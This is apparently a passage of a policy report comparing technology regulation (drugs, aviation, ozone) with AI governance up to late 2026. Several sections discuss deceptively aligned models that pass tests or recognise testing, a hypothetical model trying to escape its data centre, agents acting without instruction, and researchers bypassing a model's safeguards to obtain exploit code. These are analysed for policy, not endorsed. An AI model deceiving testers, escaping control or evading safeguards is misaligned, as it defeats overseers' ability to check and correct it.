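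People who want an agency like the FDA for AI have to show that the benefits would carry over. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the FDA's system as compulsory tests combined with a veto. The veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would, because they expect the agency to be harder to satisfy than they are. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, so a similar system for AI might be cheaper. Developers can run many tests in days, while clinical trials take years. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that requiring approval before release would favour large companies and may violate the constitutional protection of speech.

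The medicines debate also shows why officials may be too cautious. Victims of a dangerous drug and their families can blame the FDA for approving it, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually never find out that it could have saved them. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to be cautious about useful models, but the pressure might be weaker for catastrophic risk, because nobody would have seen victims of either approval or delay.

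### Commercial aviation and the 737 MAX

Flying has become far safer under heavy regulation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in a crash or an attack. Between 2018 and 2022, the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, about 39 times lower.

Governments certify aircraft designs, license pilots and control air traffic. They also investigate crashes, and in the United States the investigators belong to a separate agency from the one that writes the rules. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system. A report from a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can therefore help others fix the problem before it causes a fatal crash.

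It is hard to say how much of the improvement in air safety came from regulation, because no large country has gone without it. Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and crashes frighten away customers, so airlines have good reason to avoid them. But a single airline would have had trouble organising a shared radar system or getting its rivals to disclose their mistakes.

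The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail when a regulator relies too heavily on the company it oversees. Boeing wanted the plane to handle like earlier 737s so that airlines would not have to give pilots expensive simulator training. It added software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not mention it in the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and Boeing staff misled the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

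Faulty sensor readings led to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and Congress later tightened the rules on delegating safety certification to manufacturers.

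Both crashes fall within the period when the risk was 1 in 13.7 million, so even this failure did not undo the long improvement in safety. The failure is still a serious warning for AI, because governments depend on AI developers' expertise even more than the FAA depended on Boeing's. Hadfield and Clark (2026) write in *Regulatory Markets* that almost every government effort to regulate AI so far has left technical standards to bodies outside government. The private regulators they propose would at least not be employees of the company they check, though they would still depend on its fees.

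AI also differs from aviation in how quickly its products change. Airlines fly the same type of plane for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash can protect passengers for many years. An AI company might replace a model before anyone has finished investigating what it did.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Losing ozone could mean more skin cancer and damage to crops. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production and consumption of the main CFCs. They later agreed to phase them out, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

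Countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. In 2022, a UN-backed scientific panel predicted that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol had features that later environmental agreements have mostly lacked. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Rich countries paid poor ones to switch to other chemicals. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

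Economists disagree about how much the treaty achieved. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut their emissions before the treaty required them to, roughly as they would have if each were acting in its own interest. If so, the treaty partly recorded what governments were already willing to do. That explanation works less well for the later phase-out in poorer countries, which had less money and often less to gain. Some of the first substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce them.

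An AI treaty would be harder to enforce than the ban on CFCs, because scientists can detect CFC emissions by sampling the air but cannot detect secret AI training that way. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

CFCs were also easier to give up than advanced AI would be. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas produced it. With AI, the dangerous ability is often the thing people want. For example, the ability to find flaws in software is valuable both to a company repairing its code and to a criminal.

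### Which cases people choose

Seven examples can't show how often governments succeed, especially when people choose them to win an argument. Suppose that of 200 major rules about new technologies, 150 worked and 50 failed. If writers discuss one in five of the failures but only one in 50 of the successes, readers will read about ten failures and three successes, and may conclude that most rules fail.

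Successful rules, such as those that keep lifts safe, probably get less attention because the accidents they prevent never happen. Failed rules give people more to write about, including angry companies, delayed projects and sometimes victims.

The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* lists railways, radio, electricity, telephones, airlines and nuclear power as industries that governments were wrong to control. But it grants that governments have regulated nuclear weapons successfully for three-quarters of a century. The list leaves out that success, which is at least as relevant to catastrophic risk from AI as radio licensing is.

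People who favour regulation select cases too. The European Environment Agency report describes 14 hazards, including asbestos and the drug DES, for which early warnings could have led to earlier action. A reader who knew only these cases would think governments almost always act too late. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* uses nuclear weapons, biotechnology and lie detectors to argue that experts cannot police themselves.

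The same case can be used as evidence for both sides. Optimists cite the Montreal Protocol as a success, but CFCs are also one of the agency's 14 late lessons. The agency expects thousands of extra skin cancers because governments took so long to act after the 1974 warning. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the treaty was remarkably effective compared with most international agreements but came later than a 1975 ban would have.

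The definition of regulation also matters. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* disputes the familiar story that law lags behind technology, because governments often pay for the technology in the first place. A study of only the FDA's rules during the pandemic would leave out the vaccine purchases, which were the best part of the American response.

None of the cases shows what would have happened without regulation. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing countries, as with medicines, or by dividing a cost increase into its causes, as with reactors. Both methods rely heavily on judgement. Britain had its own drug rules in the 1960s, so the comparison is between stricter and looser regulation. An unregulated American nuclear industry might have built cheap reactors for decades, or it might have had a worse accident than Three Mile Island and lost public support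 sooner.

### What the better outcomes had in common

The cases can still suggest which conditions help regulation work. Carpenter and Ezell list several for the approval of medicines, including a clearly defined product, tests that measure known dangers, and a manageable number of companies. Aviation suggests that it also helps when small accidents and near misses happen often enough to learn from. The table applies four such conditions to the cases, though some entries are debatable.

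| Case | Could officials measure the harm? | Frequent small accidents? | Agreed tests? | Few producers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Much safer flights |
| Ozone layer | Yes | No, the damage was gradual | Yes | Yes | Chemicals almost eliminated |
| Covid vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Millions of lives saved |
| Medicines | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Fairly few | Better evidence, fewer new drugs |
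| Covid tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Harmful delay |
| Nuclear power | Only partly | No | Partly | Yes | Few new plants, disputed benefit |
| GM crops | Little harm found | No | Yes, but the rule's trigger ignored them | Yes | Very little cultivation |
| Digital locks | Poorly | Yes, if piracy counts | No | No | Obstacles to security research |

Having few producers does not explain why some government responses succeeded and others failed. The failures include nuclear reactors and GM seeds, which only a few companies designed or sold. Rules are easier to enforce in a small industry, but that helps only if the rules are good.

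The ability to measure harm seems more important. When officials can count crashes or track ozone, they can see that a rule is failing and correct it. Nuclear regulators could not learn much from the number of meltdowns, so they had trouble telling which of their many requirements mattered. But good measurement did not prevent the delay in Covid testing, because officials got the priorities wrong even though they had agreed-upon methods for checking a test.

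This pattern is suggestive at best. With so few cases and four conditions, some combination could easily fit by chance, especially if the person looking for it already knows how each case ended. A better test would be to score a new set of technologies on these conditions before looking at the results.

Frontier AI clearly meets one of the four conditions, since few companies can afford to train the most capable models. That advantage may not last for any particular ability, because other developers catch up.

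AI partly meets the condition about accidents. The failures to contain AI agents in 2026 gave officials real incidents to study. In aviation, though, a near miss is usually a crash that someone avoided, so preventing near misses prevents crashes. The AI failures noticed so far may not resemble the ones that would cause a catastrophe. A system that was good at hiding its behaviour might produce few small incidents before a large one.

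Officials can measure some of the harm from AI, such as fraud that uses cloned voices, but not how much a rule has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

The biggest gap is the lack of agreed tests. A medicines regulator knows that many drugs can damage the liver and has standard ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell think nobody has a comparable list of what might go wrong with frontier AI, let alone probabilities for each item.

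Two other differences from medicines make approval harder for AI. A molecule stays the same after the FDA approves it, while a customer can retrain an approved model or connect it to new tools. A company would have trouble selling a secret drug in large quantities, because insurers pay only for products they recognise, but an AI company can train a powerful model and use it internally for months without outsiders noticing.

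These differences suggest that governments should use different historical models for different kinds of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests governing AI through international controls like those on nuclear technology if it is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. He thinks the governance of genetic engineering might be a better guide for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. The right model could change within a few years if an AI ability starts out expensive and becomes cheap, as many have.

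Governments can also create some of the missing conditions. American officials had no power to review drugs in 1906, and they did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology, and that its system of testing drugs in phases owed a lot to cancer researchers at another government institute. The national system for pilots to report near misses also had to be built. A government that paid for better AI tests and collected reports of AI accidents would be working on the two conditions where more effort seems most likely to help.

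## Why governments might respond well

Some people expect governments to develop the knowledge and tests they need without much prompting. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued this in 2023, soon after President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety and Britain hosted an international summit on the subject.

### Would people ignore the danger?

Barnett noticed that many stories about AI catastrophe assume what he called an inattentive humanity. In these stories, society notices the danger too late, or notices it and does little. In one by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and a model tries to start a cult to help it escape from its data centre. The public forgets each incident within days, as it might forget an oil spill.

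Stefan Schubert, who commented on the story, found this implausible. People understand oil spills and don't usually take one as a sign of many more to come. He thought harm from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

Barnett thought the events of 2023 supported Schubert. Besides the order and the summit, Congress held hearings, prominent scientists signed a statement about extinction, and an open letter called for a pause in training larger models. AI had barely affected the economy by then. Barnett gave more credit to impressive new language models than to campaigners, because all this followed the models so closely.

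Barnett connected the older assumption to an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement building a program clever enough to reprogram itself, which he expected to surpass humans within weeks or even hours. Governments would have no chance to notice such a program, so they could hardly regulate it. Barnett thought this picture had become very unlikely, because companies were releasing increasingly powerful systems to the public.

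He gave three reasons to expect sensible rules:

- People plan ahead and often, though not always, listen to well-informed experts.
- AI's abilities will grow noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to demonstrate failures and study them.
- Not wanting AI to kill everyone is natural, so people will care about it without special persuasion.

Barnett still worried about hasty laws based on a poor understanding of the risk, more than about public indifference. He cited the 1998 ban on breaking digital locks as an example of how easily legislators get a technology wrong. He therefore wanted people concerned about AI to spend less effort demanding regulation and more on improving it. He also thought governments might miss the risk that AI systems' values could drift over the long term.

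### A forecast about deceptive AI

Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka named any system of tests that is "robust to deceptive alignment". A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers would reject, but behaves well during training and testing so that they will release it. Ordinary safety tests are little use against such a model because it will try to pass them.

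Barnett disagreed and made a forecast. He put a 60–90% probability on the United States adopting AI safety rules before 2035 that include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He gave examples of what he would count:

- testing the model rigorously in a simulation
- altering its internal numbers to make it "drunk" and then questioning it
- using a second model as a lie detector
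- looking inside the model for hidden motives
- making many slightly different copies in the hope that one is honest and exposes the others

In February 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave an 82% chance to what appears to be Barnett's own question on this, according to a copy of the site's listings in Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* That figure is within his range, but it reflects what traders expect to happen and is no evidence that the tests would work.

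Barnett and Habryka could both be right, because Barnett does not claim that any of these methods is foolproof. Suppose a law requires five tests and each catches 60% of deceptive models. If the tests fail independently, only about 1% of deceptive models will pass all five. If the same models fool every test because they can tell when they are being tested, 40% will pass. Either result would fulfil Barnett's forecast, but the second would leave Habryka's problem mostly unsolved. Since models increasingly recognise tests, the failures are probably not independent.

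Barnett expected regulators to adapt if deception turned out to be very hard to detect, because researchers would build deceptive models on purpose and show how often they escaped detection. Such demonstrations would help with kinds of deception that researchers know how to produce, but less with a kind that first appears in a more capable model.

A commenter on Barnett's argument objected that making AI safe might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, in which case governments would have to halt development worldwide. Barnett had considered this possibility and said he saw no strong evidence for it, while the commenter saw no strong evidence against it. The commenter also complained that the British summit had not considered a moratorium, and thought people were accepting a roughly 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, at least a thousand times the risk they accept from nuclear power.

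Each wanted the other to supply the proof. Even if the commenter is right about the difficulty, a testing law could still help, as long as the tests worked and the law stopped developers from releasing models that failed. If every advanced model failed, the law would in effect ban their release. A law that only required developers to publish the results would help much less.

### Do people plan ahead?

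Another commenter pointed out in 2023 that Britain's new AI institute was already planning tests for deception, although nobody had yet found a real case of deceptive alignment. This is a good example of a government planning ahead on expert advice. But the tests were still only plans, and the institute could not make companies pass them.

A less encouraging possibility is that everyone is relying on somebody else to deal with the risk. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that the answer depends on how and how soon governments get involved. Policymakers in Washington often told Yudkowsky and Soares that companies had their AI under control, while people in the industry said that regulation would fix the problem. Google's chief executive said that the risk was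 "actually pretty high", but that a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally against it.

*If Anyone Builds It* also reports an adviser's view that, as of June 2025, most of Congress did not believe companies that said they were building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This had changed by late 2026, at least in the White House. President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Yet he was still leaving the problem largely to the companies. In September he had asked the leading ones for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration had not explained how it would check compliance.

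### Are the dangers visible?

Barnett was largely right that AI's abilities would grow in public view. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte cited the Hugging Face break-in at a House hearing the day after OpenAI said its agents were responsible. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

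Governments did not forget these events within days. The British budget that month included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Hobbhahn's story looks much too pessimistic about governments' attention, though the funding does not show that the unit will work.

Testers can see what an AI system does more easily than how it does it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests of flight-booking agents checked only whether the agent had made the right booking. An agent could pass while making a huge mistake along the way, and a tester would have to examine every step to find it. Hidden motives are even harder to detect, since a model that successfully deceives its testers causes no incident for them to study. Barnett's argument about visible progress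 is therefore weakest for deception, the risk he chose for his forecast.

### Does concern lead to good rules?

The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave some support to the argument that people naturally care about surviving AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But that wording covers both fear of extinction and annoyance about electricity bills. A politician could please many of these voters by blocking a data centre, which would do almost nothing about deceptive models.

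Some members of Congress are interested in the risks Barnett had in mind. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. Lau and colleagues also report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Few voters would have asked for that specifically, so legislators presumably got the idea from experts. The bill has not become law, and Trahan's Republican co-author had not accepted the changes.

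### Experts inside government

Governments might also respond well because they now employ people who can test advanced AI. Britain and the United States both have institutes for this.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most powerful models before their release. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, the government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million. The October 2026 budget added £120 million. AISI cannot give companies orders, but it is close to decision-makers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that AISI's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

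The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It evaluates models for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All the major American developers take part voluntarily. In May 2026, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

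Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of three fiscal years, and a loan brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Transformer estimates that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, apparently without counting the loan. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year, but he thinks it will need closer to $100 million.

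CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed one in April 2026 after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November, the centre had no permanent director and a new name that included "Super Intelligence". It had an informal duty to report to the White House and had stopped publishing its research. Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or suppress its findings, while others thought closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money.

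### The restrictions on Fable 5

The export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 are a useful test of whether this expertise affects decisions. The government imposed the controls three days after the company released the models.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says it then found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, the government had restricted Fable 5 for doing something people could easily do with other models.

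Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

CAISI's findings may have helped persuade the government to lift a poorly aimed restriction, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they did. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the withdrawal, and that its results seem to have had little influence on what followed. It describes a struggle among the president's advisers, with the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressing the Commerce Department to help restore access. By that account, political connections had more influence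 than the government's own experts, who could have told it whether the Amazon report mattered.

British government testers may have more effect on companies than American ones. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both listed several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI had discovered, but none from its American counterpart, CAISI. A company that learns of a weakness before release can fix it without any new law. But these lists do not show which weaknesses the companies fixed because of AISI, or whether they would have delayed a release if AISI had asked.

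### Does better testing lead to better rules?

American guidance from October 2026 is a promising example of technical knowledge improving policy. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, CAISI's successor and two security agencies published ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The usual legal definition of a cybersecurity incident treats a computer system or its information as the target. The guidance adds a category for incidents that an AI agent causes by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take.

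The guidance also covers near misses and advises organisations to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Officials who thought of AI only as a tool for human hackers would probably have missed this kind of incident. But the practices are voluntary, so a careless developer can ignore them.

The executive order of June 2026 used expertise in a less convincing way. It set up a secret test of models' hacking abilities, and developers who take part give the government up to 30 days' access to any model above a certain level before releasing it to selected partners. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation recommends that federally funded research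 centres check the work, since they have the expertise and don't depend on AI companies for money.

Some secrecy makes sense because published tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But legislators cannot learn much from test results they don't see. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not published it in September.

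In Britain, stronger testing has not yet led to strong legal powers. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government was still "examining stronger legal protections" in October 2026. The government had made more progress on resilience. Two pilot projects that used AI to search government systems had helped find and fix more than a thousand possible security flaws. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about resilience, this may be a better use of expertise than a licensing law. A government can also do this without the cooperation of a legislature or an AI company.

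Governments with good AI testers can write better rules, but they don't always ask the testers first. Expertise inside government also does more to help ministers decide how to address a problem than which problem to address. A team that tests for hacking and weapons risks can tell ministers how serious those dangers are, but not whether discrimination in hiring matters more.

### Predictions that change the outcome

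People who warn that governments will misdirect their responses usually hope to prevent it. If officials listen, the warnings may help them avoid the predicted mistakes.

Suppose a legislature is considering ten AI bills, six of which are misdirected. Without criticism it would pass all ten, and a prediction that most of its laws would be misdirected would come true. But if critics explain what is wrong with the six, and legislators fix three of them before passing all ten, only three of the laws are misdirected. The prediction then looks wrong, even though the critics were right about what would have happened if they had said nothing.

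A vague warning might not help at all. If critics say only that governments usually get technology wrong, legislators might drop three of six misdirected bills and two of four good ones. Of the five laws they then passed, 60% would still be misdirected, and the public would have lost two useful laws.

Optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too. The Google executive hopes that people will rally against a high risk, but they may not if too many of them wait for others to do so. Barnett said that his forecast was no reason to relax, but a campaigner who believed it might stop working on tests for deception, which would make the forecast less likely to come true. Pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because if capable engineers decide that government is hopeless and refuse to work there, institutes like CAISI will have fewer people able to notice a bad rule.

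The prediction can still be tested, but it should be conditional. A critic could publish a list of faults in a draft law and predict that the law will fail if legislators leave them in. The critic would be wrong if legislators kept the faults and the law worked anyway. If they fixed the faults and the law worked, nobody could be sure the original would have failed, but how a similar law with those faults fared elsewhere would be good evidence.

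## What governments have done about advanced AI since 2023

Governments have adopted enough measures on AI since 2023 to allow a partial test of the prediction that their responses will be misdirected. The test is partial because many of the measures are new, governments dropped several before they could have much effect, and hardly anyone has measured whether the targeted harms have become rarer. The table shows where the measures stood in early December 2026.

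| Measure | Harm it names | Instrument | Legal force | Status | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Systemic" risks from the most capable models | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | Binding | In force since August 2025 | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Unsafe or unfair AI in areas such as hiring | Risk management, human oversight | Binding once it starts | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None yet |
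| US executive order, 2023 | Many, from discrimination to weapons | Tasks for agencies, reports from developers | Binding, mostly on agencies | Revoked January 2025 | Reporting rule never took effect |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Safety plans, ability to shut models down | Would have been binding | Vetoed September 2024 | None |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Published safety plans, incident reports | Binding, with civil penalties | In force since January 2026 | Not measured |
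| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Unsafe AI, unreliable auditors | Approved evaluators, register of auditors | Evaluation is voluntary | Signed September 2026 | Too early |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Safety plans, incident reports | Binding | Starts January 2027 | None yet |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Algorithmic discrimination | Duty of care, impact assessments | Binding | Replaced May 2026, before it started | None |
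| US order on state AI laws, 2025 | Burdens from differing state laws | Lawsuits, loss of some federal funds | Cannot itself repeal state laws | In force | Disputed |
| US order on frontier models, June 2026 | Hacking with AI | Government access before release | Voluntary for developers | In force | Not measured |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Hacking and weapons risks | Internal controls, outside auditors | Voluntary | Signed by six companies | Not measured |
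| US chip export controls | Military use of AI by China | Licences for chip sales | Binding | Loosened in 2025, partly tightened in November 2026 | Disputed |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Emotional dependence | Duties on providers | Binding | In force since July 2026 | Not measured |

About half of these measures address catastrophic risk or something close to it, so governments have not ignored it. The proportion means little, because this list covers only prominent measures about advanced AI. A list of every AI law that American states enacted in 2025 would include many more about matters such as deepfakes.

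### Laws on the most capable models

The EU has the broadest binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code that covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The rules on the most capable models took effect before those on discrimination, the opposite of what people who think governments neglect catastrophic risk would expect.

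California enacted an AI law in 2025 that was less demanding than the bill its governor vetoed in 2024. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, also covers only very large models, but it mainly requires their developers to disclose information.

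California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), companies and the public can report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and whistleblowers have legal protection. The state's technology department must also recommend updates to the law every year. This is a sensible answer to the pacing problem, although the legislature still has to adopt the updates.

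SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass any test, so a company could comply by publishing an undemanding plan and following it. New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about who tests AI. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. These laws could help companies and regulators tell competent auditors from bad ones, but SB 813's framework is voluntary, according to the California State Senate.

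The same governor was stricter about chatbots that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 child safety bills that he signed the day after SB 813. One of them, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to have plans for users in crisis, offer parental controls and undergo outside audits of child safety. A California company must therefore pay for an audit of its companion chatbot but can decline an independent assessment of whether its frontier model would help someone attack a power grid.

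Someone who puts catastrophic risk first would call this backwards. It may also reflect what auditors know how to do. They can check whether a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager a helpline number, but there is much less agreement on how to show that a frontier model is safe.

### Children, electricity and other visible harms

American candidates campaigned in 2026 on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). This fits the theory that politicians respond to harms voters can see. But legislators had acted on some of these harms before the election, and some of their laws are demanding.

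A new law in New York forbids operators to offer children 12 categories of "unsafe AI companion features". The law firm Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) lists flattery and encouraging secrecy among them. From January 2027, a chatbot may not use a child's personal information obtained more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

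This is an attempt to act on the early side of the Collingridge dilemma, before a generation grows up with chatbots that have long-term memory. The 12-hour limit is presumably a guess. A child who talks to a chatbot all day could still become attached to it, while a child who uses one for long-term support might lose something useful. Researchers could look for these effects by comparing children's chatbot use in New York and elsewhere.

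China's rules on human-like AI services address a similar harm in adults as well as children. A draft published in December 2025 would have required providers to intervene when users showed signs of addiction, and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Two governments with very different politics decided at about the same time that emotional dependence on AI needed binding rules.

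Child safety laws can conflict with privacy, because companies have to identify children without collecting much information about them. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complained that some state laws require companies to verify ages while restricting the information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). New York's law partly resolves this by letting companies use such information only to determine a user's age and requiring them to delete it immediately afterwards.

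States have also acted on data centres. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven bills on their use of energy and water, and Texas paused connecting them to the grid. Such measures may protect the electricity supply and keep other customers' bills down. But they would be a poor way to stop a developer from building a dangerous model, because the developer can train it in another state.

### From one executive order to another

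President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered a wide range of issues. AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job losses among the order's subjects and describes the order as applying mainly to the government itself. The order also required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests.

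President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order that brought back part of the same idea, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls "a full circle, completed in 17 months". The new order asks developers to give the government a month of access to a model before its release, but JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* stresses that this is voluntary this time. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

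The reversal is evidence that American officials can recognise a risk they had dismissed, but they lost time. If the 2023 system had stayed in place, the government might have had nearly three years of test reports by late 2026.

The June order also contains some measures for resilience. It directs officials to look for grant money for developers of AI that finds software flaws, and to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*). These measures are well aimed if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that dangerous abilities will spread anyway. But WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent staff and budget cuts have weakened the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has to carry out some of this work.

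### Colorado and the campaign against state laws

In 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious American law on algorithmic discrimination. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The state postponed it once, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

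By then the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued to stop the original law. No court had ruled, so nobody knows whether the state would have lost. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change but cannot fully explain it, since Colorado first postponed the law months before President Trump's order against state AI laws.

That order, from December 2025, set up a Justice Department team solely to challenge such laws in court. States whose AI rules count as "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's were invalid where they conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to override state law.

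People who want a single national rule argue that differing state laws are expensive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption. If state laws hardly slow adoption, more than nine-tenths of the estimated saving disappears.

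Whether the campaign against state laws is misdirected depends on what would replace them. Replacing 50 different rules with one good national rule could make people safer and cost companies less. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, so overriding the state laws would have removed some of companies' duties without replacing them.

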